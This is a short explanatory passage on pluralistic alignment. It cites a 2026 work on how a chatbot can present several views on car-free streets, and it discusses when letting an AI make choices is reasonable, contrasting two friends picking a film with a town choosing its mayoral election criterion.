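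Sometimes nobody needs to choose a single winner. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) give the example of a chatbot asked whether a city should create more car-free streets. It could describe the main views, answer from the point of view of someone with limited mobility, or give each answer as often as it occurs in the population. Someone still has to choose among these goals, but none of them requires the chatbot to pick a winning side, as the city must when it decides whether to close a street to cars.

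Letting an AI choose everything is most reasonable when little is at stake and everyone affected has agreed to it. Two friends who can't decide on a film can agree to let a chatbot pick one, and if they dislike its approach, they can ignore it next time. If a town agreed to let an AI choose the criterion for electing its mayor, people who hadn't agreed would also have to live with the result. If the AI chose a new criterion for each election, they wouldn't know what to challenge before the next one.
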